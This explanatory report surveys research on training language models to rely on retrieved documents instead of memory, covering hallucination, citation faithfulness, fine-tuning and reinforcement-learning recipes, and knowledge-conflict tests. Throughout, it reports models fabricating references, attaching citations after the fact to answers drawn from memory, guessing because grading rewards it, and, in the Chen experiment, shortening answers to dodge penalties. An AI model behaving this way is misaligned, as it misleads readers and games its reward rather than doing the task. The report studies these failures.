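# Training language models to rely on retrieved literature instead of their own memory

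## What it means for a model to defer to its sources

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts that writing well. The weights come to hold facts as well as grammar and style. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. The alternative is retrieval, in which software fetches documents, by web search or from a fixed collection, and places them in the model's input beside the question.

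Retrieval adds documents to a model's input without changing its weights, so the model keeps its parametric knowledge, which sometimes conflicts with the documents. Deference is the learned tendency to follow the documents, especially when there is a conflict. Developers have reason to want it because models that answer from their weights make things up. The possible drawbacks are less obvious and depend on exactly what the developers changed.

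### Answering from the weights

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles were plausible but wrong. The dissertation is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. These answers are examples of fabrication, which means stating an invented fact or citing a source that does not exist. Much of the literature calls this hallucination.

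Part of the cause lies in the training text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays and thesis titles follow none, so each one has to appear in the training text for the model to learn it. An argument that goes back to Alan Turing shows that the share of facts appearing exactly once in a sample is a fair estimate of the share the sample has missed. Kalai and colleagues prove that, after the first stage of training, a model whose probabilities match its training text should get patternless facts wrong at roughly that rate or higher. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, though not those that appear very often, such as Einstein's.

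The model could still answer "I don't know", but it often guesses instead. Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are tested. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore train them to guess.

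IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that their model Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, but that internal circuits for a "known entity" can override the refusal, sometimes wrongly. The override would be wrong when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact being asked about, and Kalai's dissertation looks like an example.

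Models also fail to recall facts they have encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had encoded over 95% of them. Most errors were failures of recall, and they were concentrated in rare facts and in questions that asked for a fact in reverse. Wikipedia facts are probably better covered in training text than most of what a researcher asks about, so the 95% figure likely overstates how much models know about research topics. Still, a model that learns to set its parametric knowledge aside stops using knowledge that is mostly good.

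References are close to a worst case for recall, because the authors, title, year and identifier must all be right. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of responses, the model named a paper that was in none of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Fifty of the 69 removed references were themselves published fabrications, so most passages had no real original to recall, but any real paper with a working identifier counted as verifiable. Even when the models named such a paper, they got the author list right only about half the time. When they got it wrong, they typically kept the real first author and made up the rest.

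*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Invented references are hard to spot by eye because each part looks correct in isolation. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes surnames from the right field in a combination that matches no paper, plausible venues, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones.

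### Answering from retrieved documents

With retrieval, the system first turns the dissertation question into a search query, such as "Adam Kalai PhD thesis". Software then extracts passages from the pages the search returns. One good passage would be the title page of Kalai's *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (2001), which gives the title, author, date and report number (CMU-CS-01-132). The software pastes this passage into the model's input with a label such as [1]. The model's weights are the same as before, but the correct title is now in its input, and copying it is far easier than recalling it. The model answers with the title, followed by [1].

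In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes a design in which the model writes only a passage's identifier and ordinary software replaces it with the full reference. If the model makes up an identifier, the software flags it because it matches nothing in the collection. This almost eliminates references to papers that do not exist, but the model can still cite a real passage that does not support its sentence.

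The retrieved passage may also be wrong. A Microsoft web page lists the same thesis, with the same report number, under the title *Better Computers for Better People*. A model that retrieved this page and copied it faithfully would give the wrong title with a real, working, relevant citation.

The method got its name, and the abbreviation RAG, from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and converted each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A retriever converted the question into a vector too and picked the five or ten passages that matched it best. A generator, a small language model called BART, then took the question together with a passage and wrote an answer. In one version the system scored a candidate answer *y* to a question *x* by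 summing over the retrieved passages *z*:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

To find the probability of an answer, the model calculates the answer's probability given each passage, weights it by the retriever's relevance score for that passage, and adds the results. Most later systems instead put all the passages into one input.

Lewis and colleagues tested how closely the system's answers followed its documents by swapping the documents. They asked who held 82 leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a Wikipedia copy from the matching year, the system got 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders right. With the other year's copy, it got 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders right. The system deferred to its documents strongly but not completely. On a standard set of questions, it still answered 11.8% correctly when no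 retrieved passage contained the answer, so those answers must have come from its weights.

A year later Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, applied the idea to chat. Without retrieval, their BART model described the French footballer Thierry Henry as a former England youth player born in 1931. Researchers in the lab rated samples of 100 responses on topics that the training conversations had not covered. They found some false content in 68.2% of responses from plain BART, and in 9.6% and 7.9% from the two best retrieval versions, which used five documents each. With 25 documents, the 7.9% rose to 19.8%. The raters also found most of the retrieval models less engaging than plain BART. Shuster and colleagues call these drops slight, but the raters found 71.2% of responses from one of the two best versions engaging, compared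 with 85.5% from plain BART, a larger gap than sampling noise would usually produce.

### Search, instructions and training

In this report, a model defers to its sources when training has changed its weights so that it prefers retrieved documents to its own memory, even when nobody asks it to. People call this "grounding a model in its sources", but they also use that phrase for giving a model search or adding an instruction to the prompt, such as "use only these documents". Those two methods change only the model's input, and the instruction has an effect only while it is in the prompt.

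Lewis's and Shuster's teams both trained their models with retrieved passages in the input and compared them with models trained without any. The gains in these early comparisons come from search and training together and can't be divided between the two.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave four models the same prompt and the same five passages per question. The prompt told the models to answer only from the numbered passages and to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. One model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other three were search agents that separate teams had built from it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The share of questions declined ranged from 15% to 52% across the models. Since the prompt and passages were the same, the difference must come from training, so how strongly an instruction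 affects a model depends on the model's weights.

However, those agents were rewarded for correct final answers, so they could learn to search without learning to prefer a document over their own recall. Some developers teach the opposite priority. In *ConfQA* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a model to answer from its weights when it could and to admit uncertainty otherwise. Their system waits for retrieved documents only when the model admits uncertainty or the question concerns facts that change over time.

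A model's deference to its sources can be observed in a knowledge conflict, when a retrieved document and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. When the two agree, the model gives the same answer whichever one it relied on, so a citation that supports the answer does not show that the model used the cited document.

### Five properties of a cited claim

A cited claim can fail in five ways, and checking for one gives little information about the others. For example, someone might ask when Harrow Bridge, a fictional bridge, opened. The correct answer is 1931.

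Suppose the model answers 1931 and cites Ellery's *History of Harrow Bridge*, a book that nobody wrote. The year is right, and the model may have good reason to be confident of it, but the source does not exist. (This failure is never quite alone, since a book that does not exist cannot support or shape anything either.)

In another answer, the model cited a real 1929 newspaper article, which reported that work had begun and should take about two years. From this, the model concluded "probably 1931". That is correct and suitably cautious, but the article does not report an opening. The answer therefore lacks citation support, which requires a source to back the sentence it is attached to. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that correct answers with unsupporting citations are a well-known pattern.

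Next, the model cites the town council's page, which gives 1931. A reader who checks the citation will find nothing wrong, but the 1931 came from the model's weights, and the model attached the page afterwards because it happened to match. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the source supports the statement and also helped to cause it. The difference starts to matter when the page and the weights disagree, because a model that post-rationalizes may keep its own answer and look for a source to cite for it.

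To test whether Command R+, a model built for cited answers, cites the documents it actually used, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from one of its answers, pasted it into a retrieved document that the model had not cited, and ran the question again. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document 57% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on their smaller models, but counted every case and added a control without the pasted words. For the Qwen model, the rate was between 9% and 15% on three sets of questions from Wikipedia and about 3% on a set from the web. In one case, pasting four words into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon made the model cite it instead of the article on the actor Heath Ledger. The three search agents did no better than the model they came from. Since the model and the counting both changed, the lower figures don't show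 that the 57% was wrong for Command R+. When a citation moves to a document with a copied phrase, it shows that the model picks citations partly by matching words, but it is weaker evidence that the answer came from the model's weights.

A claim can be faithful to its source and still be false. If the council's page contains the misprint 1913 and the model copies and cites it, the source exists, supports the claim and shaped it, but the claim is wrong. Tay makes the same point with a flat-Earth paper, which can be cited perfectly faithfully. Context faithfulness is the degree to which an answer contains only what the supplied documents support, whether or not those documents are accurate. The Microsoft page with the wrong thesis title is a real example of this problem.

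Finally, suppose the only source is an anonymous forum post. The model takes the year 1931 from it, and the year is right. But the model calls the date "firmly established", although such posts are right perhaps half the time. This is an overconfident citation, which makes a claim, even a true one, look better established than the source or the wider evidence allows.

Confidence is the only one of the five properties that can't be judged from a single answer. In the same way, we can check a weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain only by seeing whether it rains on about 70% of all the days with that forecast. Calibration is this match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. Models tend to be overconfident. On one set of factual questions, *ConfQA* found that Llama-3.1-70B was right 33% of the time when it reported 80% confidence.

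Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not known. It prevents errors but also reduces the number of right answers. On the same set of questions, Meta's training combined with a prompt to answer only if confident cut wrong answers from 25.7% to 4.4%, but right answers also fell, from 58.7% to 39.4%. Abstention can also make a model look better than it is. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested, 10.2%, but it declined about half the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Models that search still need to abstain when the search finds nothing useful, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual grading rewards a guess in that case too.

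### Three questions for the evidence

Early results make it plausible that training a model to defer reduces fabrication much more than search alone does. But a system that can no longer cite imaginary papers may attach its unsupported claims to real ones, and counting fake references would not detect this.

A model that relies on retrieved documents should be as confident as their quality warrants, so it needs some ability to judge that quality. If it learns only to follow the documents, it could present claims from a forum post and a careful trial with equal confidence, with a citation for each. It might also answer whenever the search returns something, however poor, instead of abstaining.

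Deference could make a model worse at synthesis and original work. Synthesis means weighing and combining several sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states alone. Original work means producing a new argument, hypothesis, method, analysis or proof. Taken literally, a rule to write only what the documents support leaves little room for synthesis and none for original work. Only experiments can show whether models learn the rule that literally.

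## Training experiments: how models are taught to follow documents

Most models already get some practice in using documents. After the first stage of training, developers fine-tune a model, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of chosen examples. In instruction tuning, a very common kind of fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good response, and some requests come with a passage to work from. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that this teaches models to defer to the passage, as one would expect, but that most of the effect then wears off.

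### Why ordinary fine-tuning is not enough

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, each with about 7 billion weights, on three public instruction datasets. During training, they tested the models on inputs that contradicted what the models had already learned, including biographies of real people with details swapped and passages about invented world events. For Llama2-7B, the share of answers that followed the input rose from 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to around 35%. Scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading kept improving long after this decline began, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline. Instructing the model in the prompt to prioritize the context did not stop it.

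They then changed the training set to find the cause. Removing every example that mentioned a country or a capital did not prevent the decline on questions about capitals, so the model was not just memorizing the relevant facts. Keeping only the examples that came with a passage did not prevent it either. Even training on SQuAD, a set of reading questions in which every passage contains the answer word for word, produced a decline. The decline nearly stopped when they removed the quarter of the examples that the model could most easily answer without the passage.

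If a passage mentions that Emmy loved playing the violin, a model asked which instrument Emmy played can find the answer only in the passage. If the passage and question are about Einstein instead, the model can answer from memory. Early in training, the model does badly on examples like Emmy's, and training on those errors pushes it toward reading the passage. Once it reads well, most of the remaining error comes from examples like Einstein's, and relying on memory reduces that error further.

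Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a toy network with a single layer. Its input is a context *c* (Bangkok), a subject *s* (Thailand) and a relation *r* (capital), and it scores each possible answer as

score = a_c · v_c + a_s · v_s + a_r · v_r

Each *v* is how strongly a word supports the answer, and each *a* is the attention, or weight, that the network puts on that word. Under the paper's assumptions, the first training step shifts attention from the subject to the context, and the second shifts it back. In the real Llama model, attention to the passage also rose and then fell, though the paper doesn't present this as proof that the same mechanism is at work.

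It is debatable whether the decline is a fault. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared instruction-tuned models from three families with the untuned originals and found that the tuned ones followed short, unsupported false statements less often. It calls this the calibrated response because the statements were false. That seems right for such statements, but it can't explain all of Goyal's results. One of their tests asks the model to write a phrase ending in "heavy" and then supplies "Absence makes the heart grow". The test contains no false claim for the model to distrust, yet the model's success at following the instruction also rose, from 40% to 70%, and then fell.

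Part of the problem may be a shortage of suitable examples. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) scored the examples in three instruction fine-tuning datasets by how much the response depended on text from the user, and found that few depended on it strongly. Marking those few during fine-tuning improved the models on reading tasks.

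### Altered documents

A more direct remedy is to change a fact in the passage and train the model to give the changed answer, so that recalling the true one no longer helps. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents 99,094 such examples, built from SQuAD and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with supporting documents.

One example uses a passage about Lourdes, where the Virgin Mary is said to have appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous in 1858. The question is to whom she appeared. Software finds the answer in the passage and replaces it throughout with another person's name, drawn at random from a bank of 76,953 people, places, organizations, dates and other entries. In this case it draws Kiyomori, a twelfth-century Japanese warlord, and "Kiyomori" becomes the correct answer for training.

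Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for a one-word answer is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the target. With the original passage, a model might give "Bernadette" a probability of 95%, whether the name came from the passage or from memory. The loss is then 0.05, so the example barely changes the weights. With the altered passage, a model that relies on memory might give "Kiyomori" only 10%. The loss is then 2.3, and only the passage contains information that can reduce it.

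The swaps are made without regard to meaning. One altered passage gives the actor David Soul's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". Another example in the paper looks broken. The question asks which island group uses the rufiyaa, and the target answer is Sri Lanka, but the printed extract from the altered passage still gives the Maldives. Training on such an example would teach a model to contradict its document. Ju and colleagues report that all 200 passages in an automated audit passed every check, but they drew those passages from the SQuAD half of the data, and the rufiyaa question is in the other half. They have not yet trained a model on the set, so its effect has not been measured.

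Goyal and colleagues did train on similar data, with mixed results. With one altered passage for every ten examples in the original instruction set, Llama2-7B became much better at following altered biographies. It did not improve on the "heavy" test, so it had not learned a general habit of following its input. Its accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions also fell from 76% to 62%, which is surprising because those passages are true and contain the answers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the altered examples discourage answers that match the facts. A model can get an altered example right by reading the passage, but it can also improve its odds by avoiding whatever it remembers, which lowers accuracy when the passage is correct. With only 1% altered examples in a different instruction set, they saw little benefit and no significant harm.

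An older recipe guards against this by mixing several kinds of example. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, called it knowledge-aware fine-tuning, or KAFT. If the passage answers the question, the target is the answer in the passage, which is true in some examples and altered in others. If the passage is irrelevant or missing, the target is whatever the original model answered from memory. With *M* for the original model, *M′* for the trained one, *c* for the passage, *q* for the question and *a* for the answer in the passage, the rule is

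M′(c + q) = a, if the passage answers the question
M′(c + q) = M(q), if it does not

The model also learns to label its answers. Given a passage altered to put Roger Waters and David Gilmour in the Rolling Stones, the trained model answers "The Rolling Stones (from context)", while the original model answers "Pink Floyd". Li and colleagues worked with T5 models of 3 and 13 billion weights and PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion. Before this training, larger models were more likely to ignore a passage that contradicted what they had memorized.

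When a search finds nothing useful, KAFT trains the model to give the answer it remembers, even if that answer is wrong. Li and colleagues found that using the true answer instead made models more likely to ignore relevant passages, presumably because the models kept seeing correct answers that were not in the passage. Many users would prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer from memory, though they at least get a warning from the label. KAFT also defines a relevant passage as one that implies an answer, so a forum post and a careful trial are equally relevant if both imply an answer. Li and colleagues mention ranking sources by trustworthiness as a possible extension.

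Training on documents can also damage other skills. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model's answers became more faithful to the text, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers explain only part of the drop, since scores still fell considerably among answers of similar length. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained with passages followed them more closely, but also stored less knowledge in their weights and used less of it. If that holds generally, a model trained to rely on documents has less knowledge of its own to check them against or to use when they are inadequate.

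### Contrasting faithful and unfaithful answers

Training on altered passages teaches a model which answer to give, but not what to leave out. In contrastive tuning, the model sees good and bad answers to the same question and learns to tell them apart. In *SI-FACT*, Fu (2025) had Llama3-8B-Instruct write such answers for its own training. According to the passage in one example, Arnold Schwarzenegger lobbied AM General for a civilian Humvee, which the company produced in 1992. The question is when the company produced it. The good answers are "In 1992" and a rewording of it. One bad answer gives 1989, another gives 1992 but adds that Schwarzenegger had promised a cameo in *Terminator 3*, and a third describes his Humvees without giving the year.

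Fu's software takes the vector that the model's last layer produces for each answer, together with its passage and question, and measures how similar these vectors are. The loss for each example is

L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ)) ]

where s₊ is the similarity between the two good answers, each s₋ is the similarity between the original good answer and one of the three bad ones, and τ sets how heavily the most similar bad answers count. Training therefore moves the good answers together and the bad ones away.

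The *Terminator* example targets an important kind of fabrication, in which a model adds an invented detail to a correct answer. But the recipe counts any outside information as a fault, even when it is true. A model that learned this rule thoroughly would have trouble with synthesis.

Fu tested the model on two sets of common-sense questions with machine-written misleading passages, so "following the context" meant giving the misleading answer. On one set, the model followed the passage 76.0% of the time after training, compared with 57.3% before. The paper's headline gain of 6.2% is the trained model's lead, in percentage points, over the best competing method on this set. That method needs no training and adjusts the model's word probabilities as it writes. On the other set, the lead was only 1.3 points. Without training, the best prompt for each set came within 6.8 points of the trained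 model on the first and 1.6 on the second. Fu also retested general skills and found small changes, from a gain of 0.4 points on trivia to a loss of 1.9 on science questions.

Other teams have pursued the same goal with different training methods. Context-DPO uses direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one (here, the one that follows the document) relative to the other. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compared this method with several others, including its own, ProbeRAG. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an altered document, both for single-step questions and for harder questions whose documents contain several altered facts.

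| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, single step | Llama-3.1-8B, several conflicts | Qwen3-8B, single step | Qwen3-8B, several conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document only | 49.0 | 22.5 | 64.2 | 50.2 |
| Best of three prompting methods | 74.7 | 61.2 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Context-DPO | 76.7 | 67.7 | 63.9 | 50.1 |
| CANOE, another training method | 77.7 | 74.2 | 86.5 | 81.7 |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7 | 87.7 | 94.3 | 89.7 |

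With the Llama model, a good prompt does almost as well on single-step questions as Context-DPO and CANOE. On Qwen, Context-DPO brings no improvement, while CANOE adds more than 20 points. A training method that works on one model may therefore not work on another of the same size.

ProbeRAG comes closest to acting on Goyal's diagnosis that the model's attention drifts away from the document. It splits the document into single statements and keeps those most similar to the question. A small classifier, called a probe, then uses the model's internal activity to predict whether each statement conflicts with the model's memory. ProbeRAG marks the conflicting statements, and fine-tuning adds a second loss that rises as the model's attention to them falls. The researchers trained the probe on a separate set of facts, each in an original and an altered version, and found that it still detected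 conflicts in retrieved passages. A detected conflict could also be a reason to check the document or warn the reader. ProbeRAG uses it only to make the model attend to the document more, which shows how far this line of work has gone toward deference.

### Rewarding the final answer

The recipes so far hand the model a passage. A search agent has to find its own, and developers usually train one by reinforcement learning. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, let a model alternate between reasoning and searching. When the model writes a query, the software pauses it, fetches three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, adds them to the input and lets it continue. The model can search again or give a final answer, which earns the reward

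r(x, y) = EM(a_pred, a_gold)

Here *x* is the question and *y* is everything the model wrote. EM (exact match) is 1 if the predicted answer has the same wording as the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

The model is rewarded only for a correct answer. If the question is when Harrow Bridge opened, the model gets 1 for "1931" whether it read the date on the council's page, remembered it and ignored the page, or guessed without searching. Citing a source or honestly stating its confidence would add nothing to the score. "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong year, so training creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks.

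The training can still indirectly teach the model to defer to passages. The passages and the reference answers in the two training sets both come largely from Wikipedia, so following a relevant passage usually earns a reward. The model gets little practice with unreliable sources, and the reward doesn't specifically encourage learning to spot them.

Jin and colleagues included controls that the early experiments by Lewis's and Shuster's teams lacked. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model answered 43.1% correctly after reinforcement learning with search. The untrained model got 18.1% from memory, 30.4% with one round of retrieval run by the software, and 20.6% with a prompt that let it search while reasoning. A model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning but without search got 27.6%. Training and software-run retrieval each improved accuracy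 on their own, but training with search improved it most. The gain over ordinary retrieval was smaller for the 3-billion-weight model, which rose from 27.0% to 32.5%.

The text in a search session comes partly from the model and partly from Wikipedia, and Jin and colleagues updated the weights using only the words that the model wrote. Without this restriction, the 7-billion-weight model's average score on seven question-answering tests fell from 43.1% to 34.3%. These tests do not measure whether the agent kept its other skills.

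Related training methods change the reward only slightly. *ReSearch* (2025) gives partial credit when the answer shares words with the reference answer, and also rewards the correct format. *R1-Searcher* (2025) trains the model in two stages, first to use the retrieval system and then to solve questions with it. An agent trained this way may search often and answer well, but it would have to learn to cite its sources accurately from other training.

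### Rewarding cited answers

Reinforcement learning can reward citations too, if a person or another model judges them. In 2021 OpenAI built WebGPT by training GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model searched, opened pages and copied out quotations, then wrote an answer that cited them. People compared pairs of answers, and a second model, trained to predict their preferences, supplied the reward. The raters judged factual claims by the quotations provided, so they did not have to research each question themselves. OpenAI's researchers recognized that this could favor quotations that look convincing even if they misrepresent the wider evidence, because training reinforces whatever gets high ratings. The model may then cite sources with too much confidence.

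DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, had to support each answer with a quotation copied word for word from a page, and its software prevented it from altering the quotation. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. They accepted 80% of its answers to a set of factual questions and 67% of its answers to questions that needed longer explanations. In its best-known mistake, GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The answer met the standard of citation support because the quotation was real and supported it.

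Human ratings are slow and expensive, and a long research report has no single reference answer to match. *DR Tulu* (2025), an open recipe for deep research systems, therefore grades responses with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that change during training. Its prompt tells the model to support every nontrivial claim with retrieved evidence, wrap the exact words of the claim in a citation tag, use only the identifiers of passages that the search returned, and leave filler text uncited.

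These rules are stricter than those of most search agents, and they make citations easier to check because a grader can compare the tagged words with the passage. But training makes the model follow the prompt more closely only where the reward depends on doing so. A rubric rewards accurate citation only if its criteria mention it and its grader reads the passages. Even a careful grader cannot rule out post-rationalization by checking that the passage matches.

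### Training the model's own answers

Two recent methods aim to reduce fabrication by improving what a model states from its weights, rather than by training it to defer to documents. They offer a comparison for all the approaches above.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used documents only during training, and only to check the model's answers. The model answers requests without seeing any documents. Software retrieves web pages related to the request, and a larger model compares the whole answer with them. The reward is 1 if the larger model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

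For each request, the model writes several answers, and training favors those that score above the group's average. Suppose it writes eight answers to a question about an obscure singer. In six it invents a birthplace that the pages contradict, and in two it says it doesn't know. The six score 0 and the two score 1, so the average is 0.25, and training makes the two more likely and the six less likely. When the model usually gets a question right, nearly all its answers score 1, so training changes little. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model helps preserve the correct answers. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model learned to write very short answers, which contain few claims that the pages could contradict.

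The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. For the larger one, the share of false claims in open-ended writing fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, a reported reduction of 39.3%. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the drop was almost entirely in false claims.

Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The paper's abstract describes this as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers, but those figures are percentage points, and the relative reductions are about 62% and 43%. Wrong answers fell largely because the model abstained, on 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions. The paper's figures imply that right answers also fell, from about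 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When Chen and colleagues told the model to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before, so it had not forgotten the facts.

The all-or-nothing reward did better than a graded one. A model rewarded for the percentage of its claims that the documents supported drifted toward safe, general statements, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the AlpacaEval score was 53.9, and the average over ten tests of general skills was 62.2, compared with 61.6 before training. These tests were not a fully independent check, because Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of them fell by more than 10%.

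The reward penalizes contradictions, but a web page will rarely contradict a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. A model could invent a plausible reference and still receive the full reward. None of the tests asked for references, so it is unknown whether this method reduces this kind of fabrication.

A model that admits uncertainty can then search for the answer. In *ConfRAG*, a later version of the *ConfQA* paper, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained Llama-3.1-70B to say when it was unsure. They asked it about 3,000 simple facts from a public database. When it answered correctly, the training target was the correct answer; otherwise, the target was "I am unsure about the answer". Every example included the instruction to answer only if confident.

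They also tried always using the correct answer as the target. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, this model answered wrongly 68.4% of the time, almost double the 35.2% of the untrained model with the same instruction. Training the model on facts it didn't know apparently taught it to answer even when it didn't know the answer. With "unsure" as the target, the model answered wrongly only 2.1% of the time, but it answered correctly only 4.9% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the original model without the instruction. Without search, a model this cautious isn't much use on such questions.

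Huang and colleagues therefore connected the model to a search system that takes over when the model is unsure. The table shows the percentage results on CRAG, the question set used for the *ConfQA* figures in the previous section.

| Set-up | Right | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, from memory | 58.7 | 15.6 | 25.7 |
| Trained model, told to answer only if confident | 39.4 | 56.2 | 4.4 |
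| Trained model, with search when unsure | 62.3 | 14.2 | 23.5 |
| Search for every question | 61.1 | 15.1 | 23.8 |

Selective search was about as accurate as constant search and cut the typical response time from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds. The training barely changed general knowledge scores, which went from 82.7 to 82.8 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 66.3 to 65.4 on a harder version. However, Huang and colleagues ran these knowledge tests on the trained model without the instruction to answer only if confident. Without that instruction, the training reduces wrong answers on CRAG only slightly, to 23.4%.

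Adding search raised wrong answers from 4.4% back up to 23.5% (last column). Of the questions that the trained model declined to answer, the search system got about 41% right and 34% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. Ordinary Llama-3.1-70B wrote these answers from the search results, without any special training in how to use them. The same arrangement worked far better on SimpleQA, with 77.2% right and 11.5% wrong. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the many CRAG questions that require reasoning over the search results as well as finding them.

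## Tests with wrong, irrelevant or conflicting documents

Most of the training methods above reward a model for following its documents. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the documents are right and how often the model would have been right without them.

### The arithmetic of deference

Suppose that a model's memory is right with probability *a* and the retrieved source is right with probability *r*. A model that always follows the source is right with probability *r*, however good its memory is. A perfect judge, which picks the right answer whenever memory or the source has it, fails only when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the judge's accuracy is

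1 − (1 − a)(1 − r)

On specialist questions, a model's memory might be right 80% of the time and its sources 90%. Always following the sources would then raise accuracy to 90%, while choosing perfectly between memory and sources would raise it to 98%. On textbook questions, memory might be right 95% of the time and pages from an open web search 85%. Always following the sources would then lower accuracy to 85%, while choosing perfectly would raise it to 99%.

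The difference comes from the cases in which exactly one of the two is right. The source is the right one in this share of them:

r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)]

In these conflicts, the document is right about 69% of the time on specialist questions and 23% of the time on textbook questions. A judge that chooses between the document and the model's memory must therefore be right more than 69% of the time on specialist questions to beat always trusting the document, and more than 77% of the time on textbook questions to beat always trusting memory.

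Independence means that the source is equally likely to be right whether or not memory is. In practice the two often share errors, because models learn from much of the same text that searches return. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeats a scientific claim that no longer stands. A search that returned the original paper would confirm the mistake. Errors also tend to coincide on obscure topics, where both memory and sources are usually worse. In the extreme case, memory is wrong whenever the source is, and a perfect judge gets 90% on the specialist questions, no better than plain deference.

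Experimenters who plant errors in documents avoid this problem, since the model has never seen those errors. That makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means the model can use its memory to detect planted errors more reliably than many real mistakes.

### Planted errors

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from memory and then with a document in which the researchers had changed the answer. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and replaced names with similar names, invented names or joke names, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. They also tested the unaltered documents, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by ignoring every document.

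| Model | Followed the document when only memory was right (%) | Followed the document when only the document was right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 84.1 |

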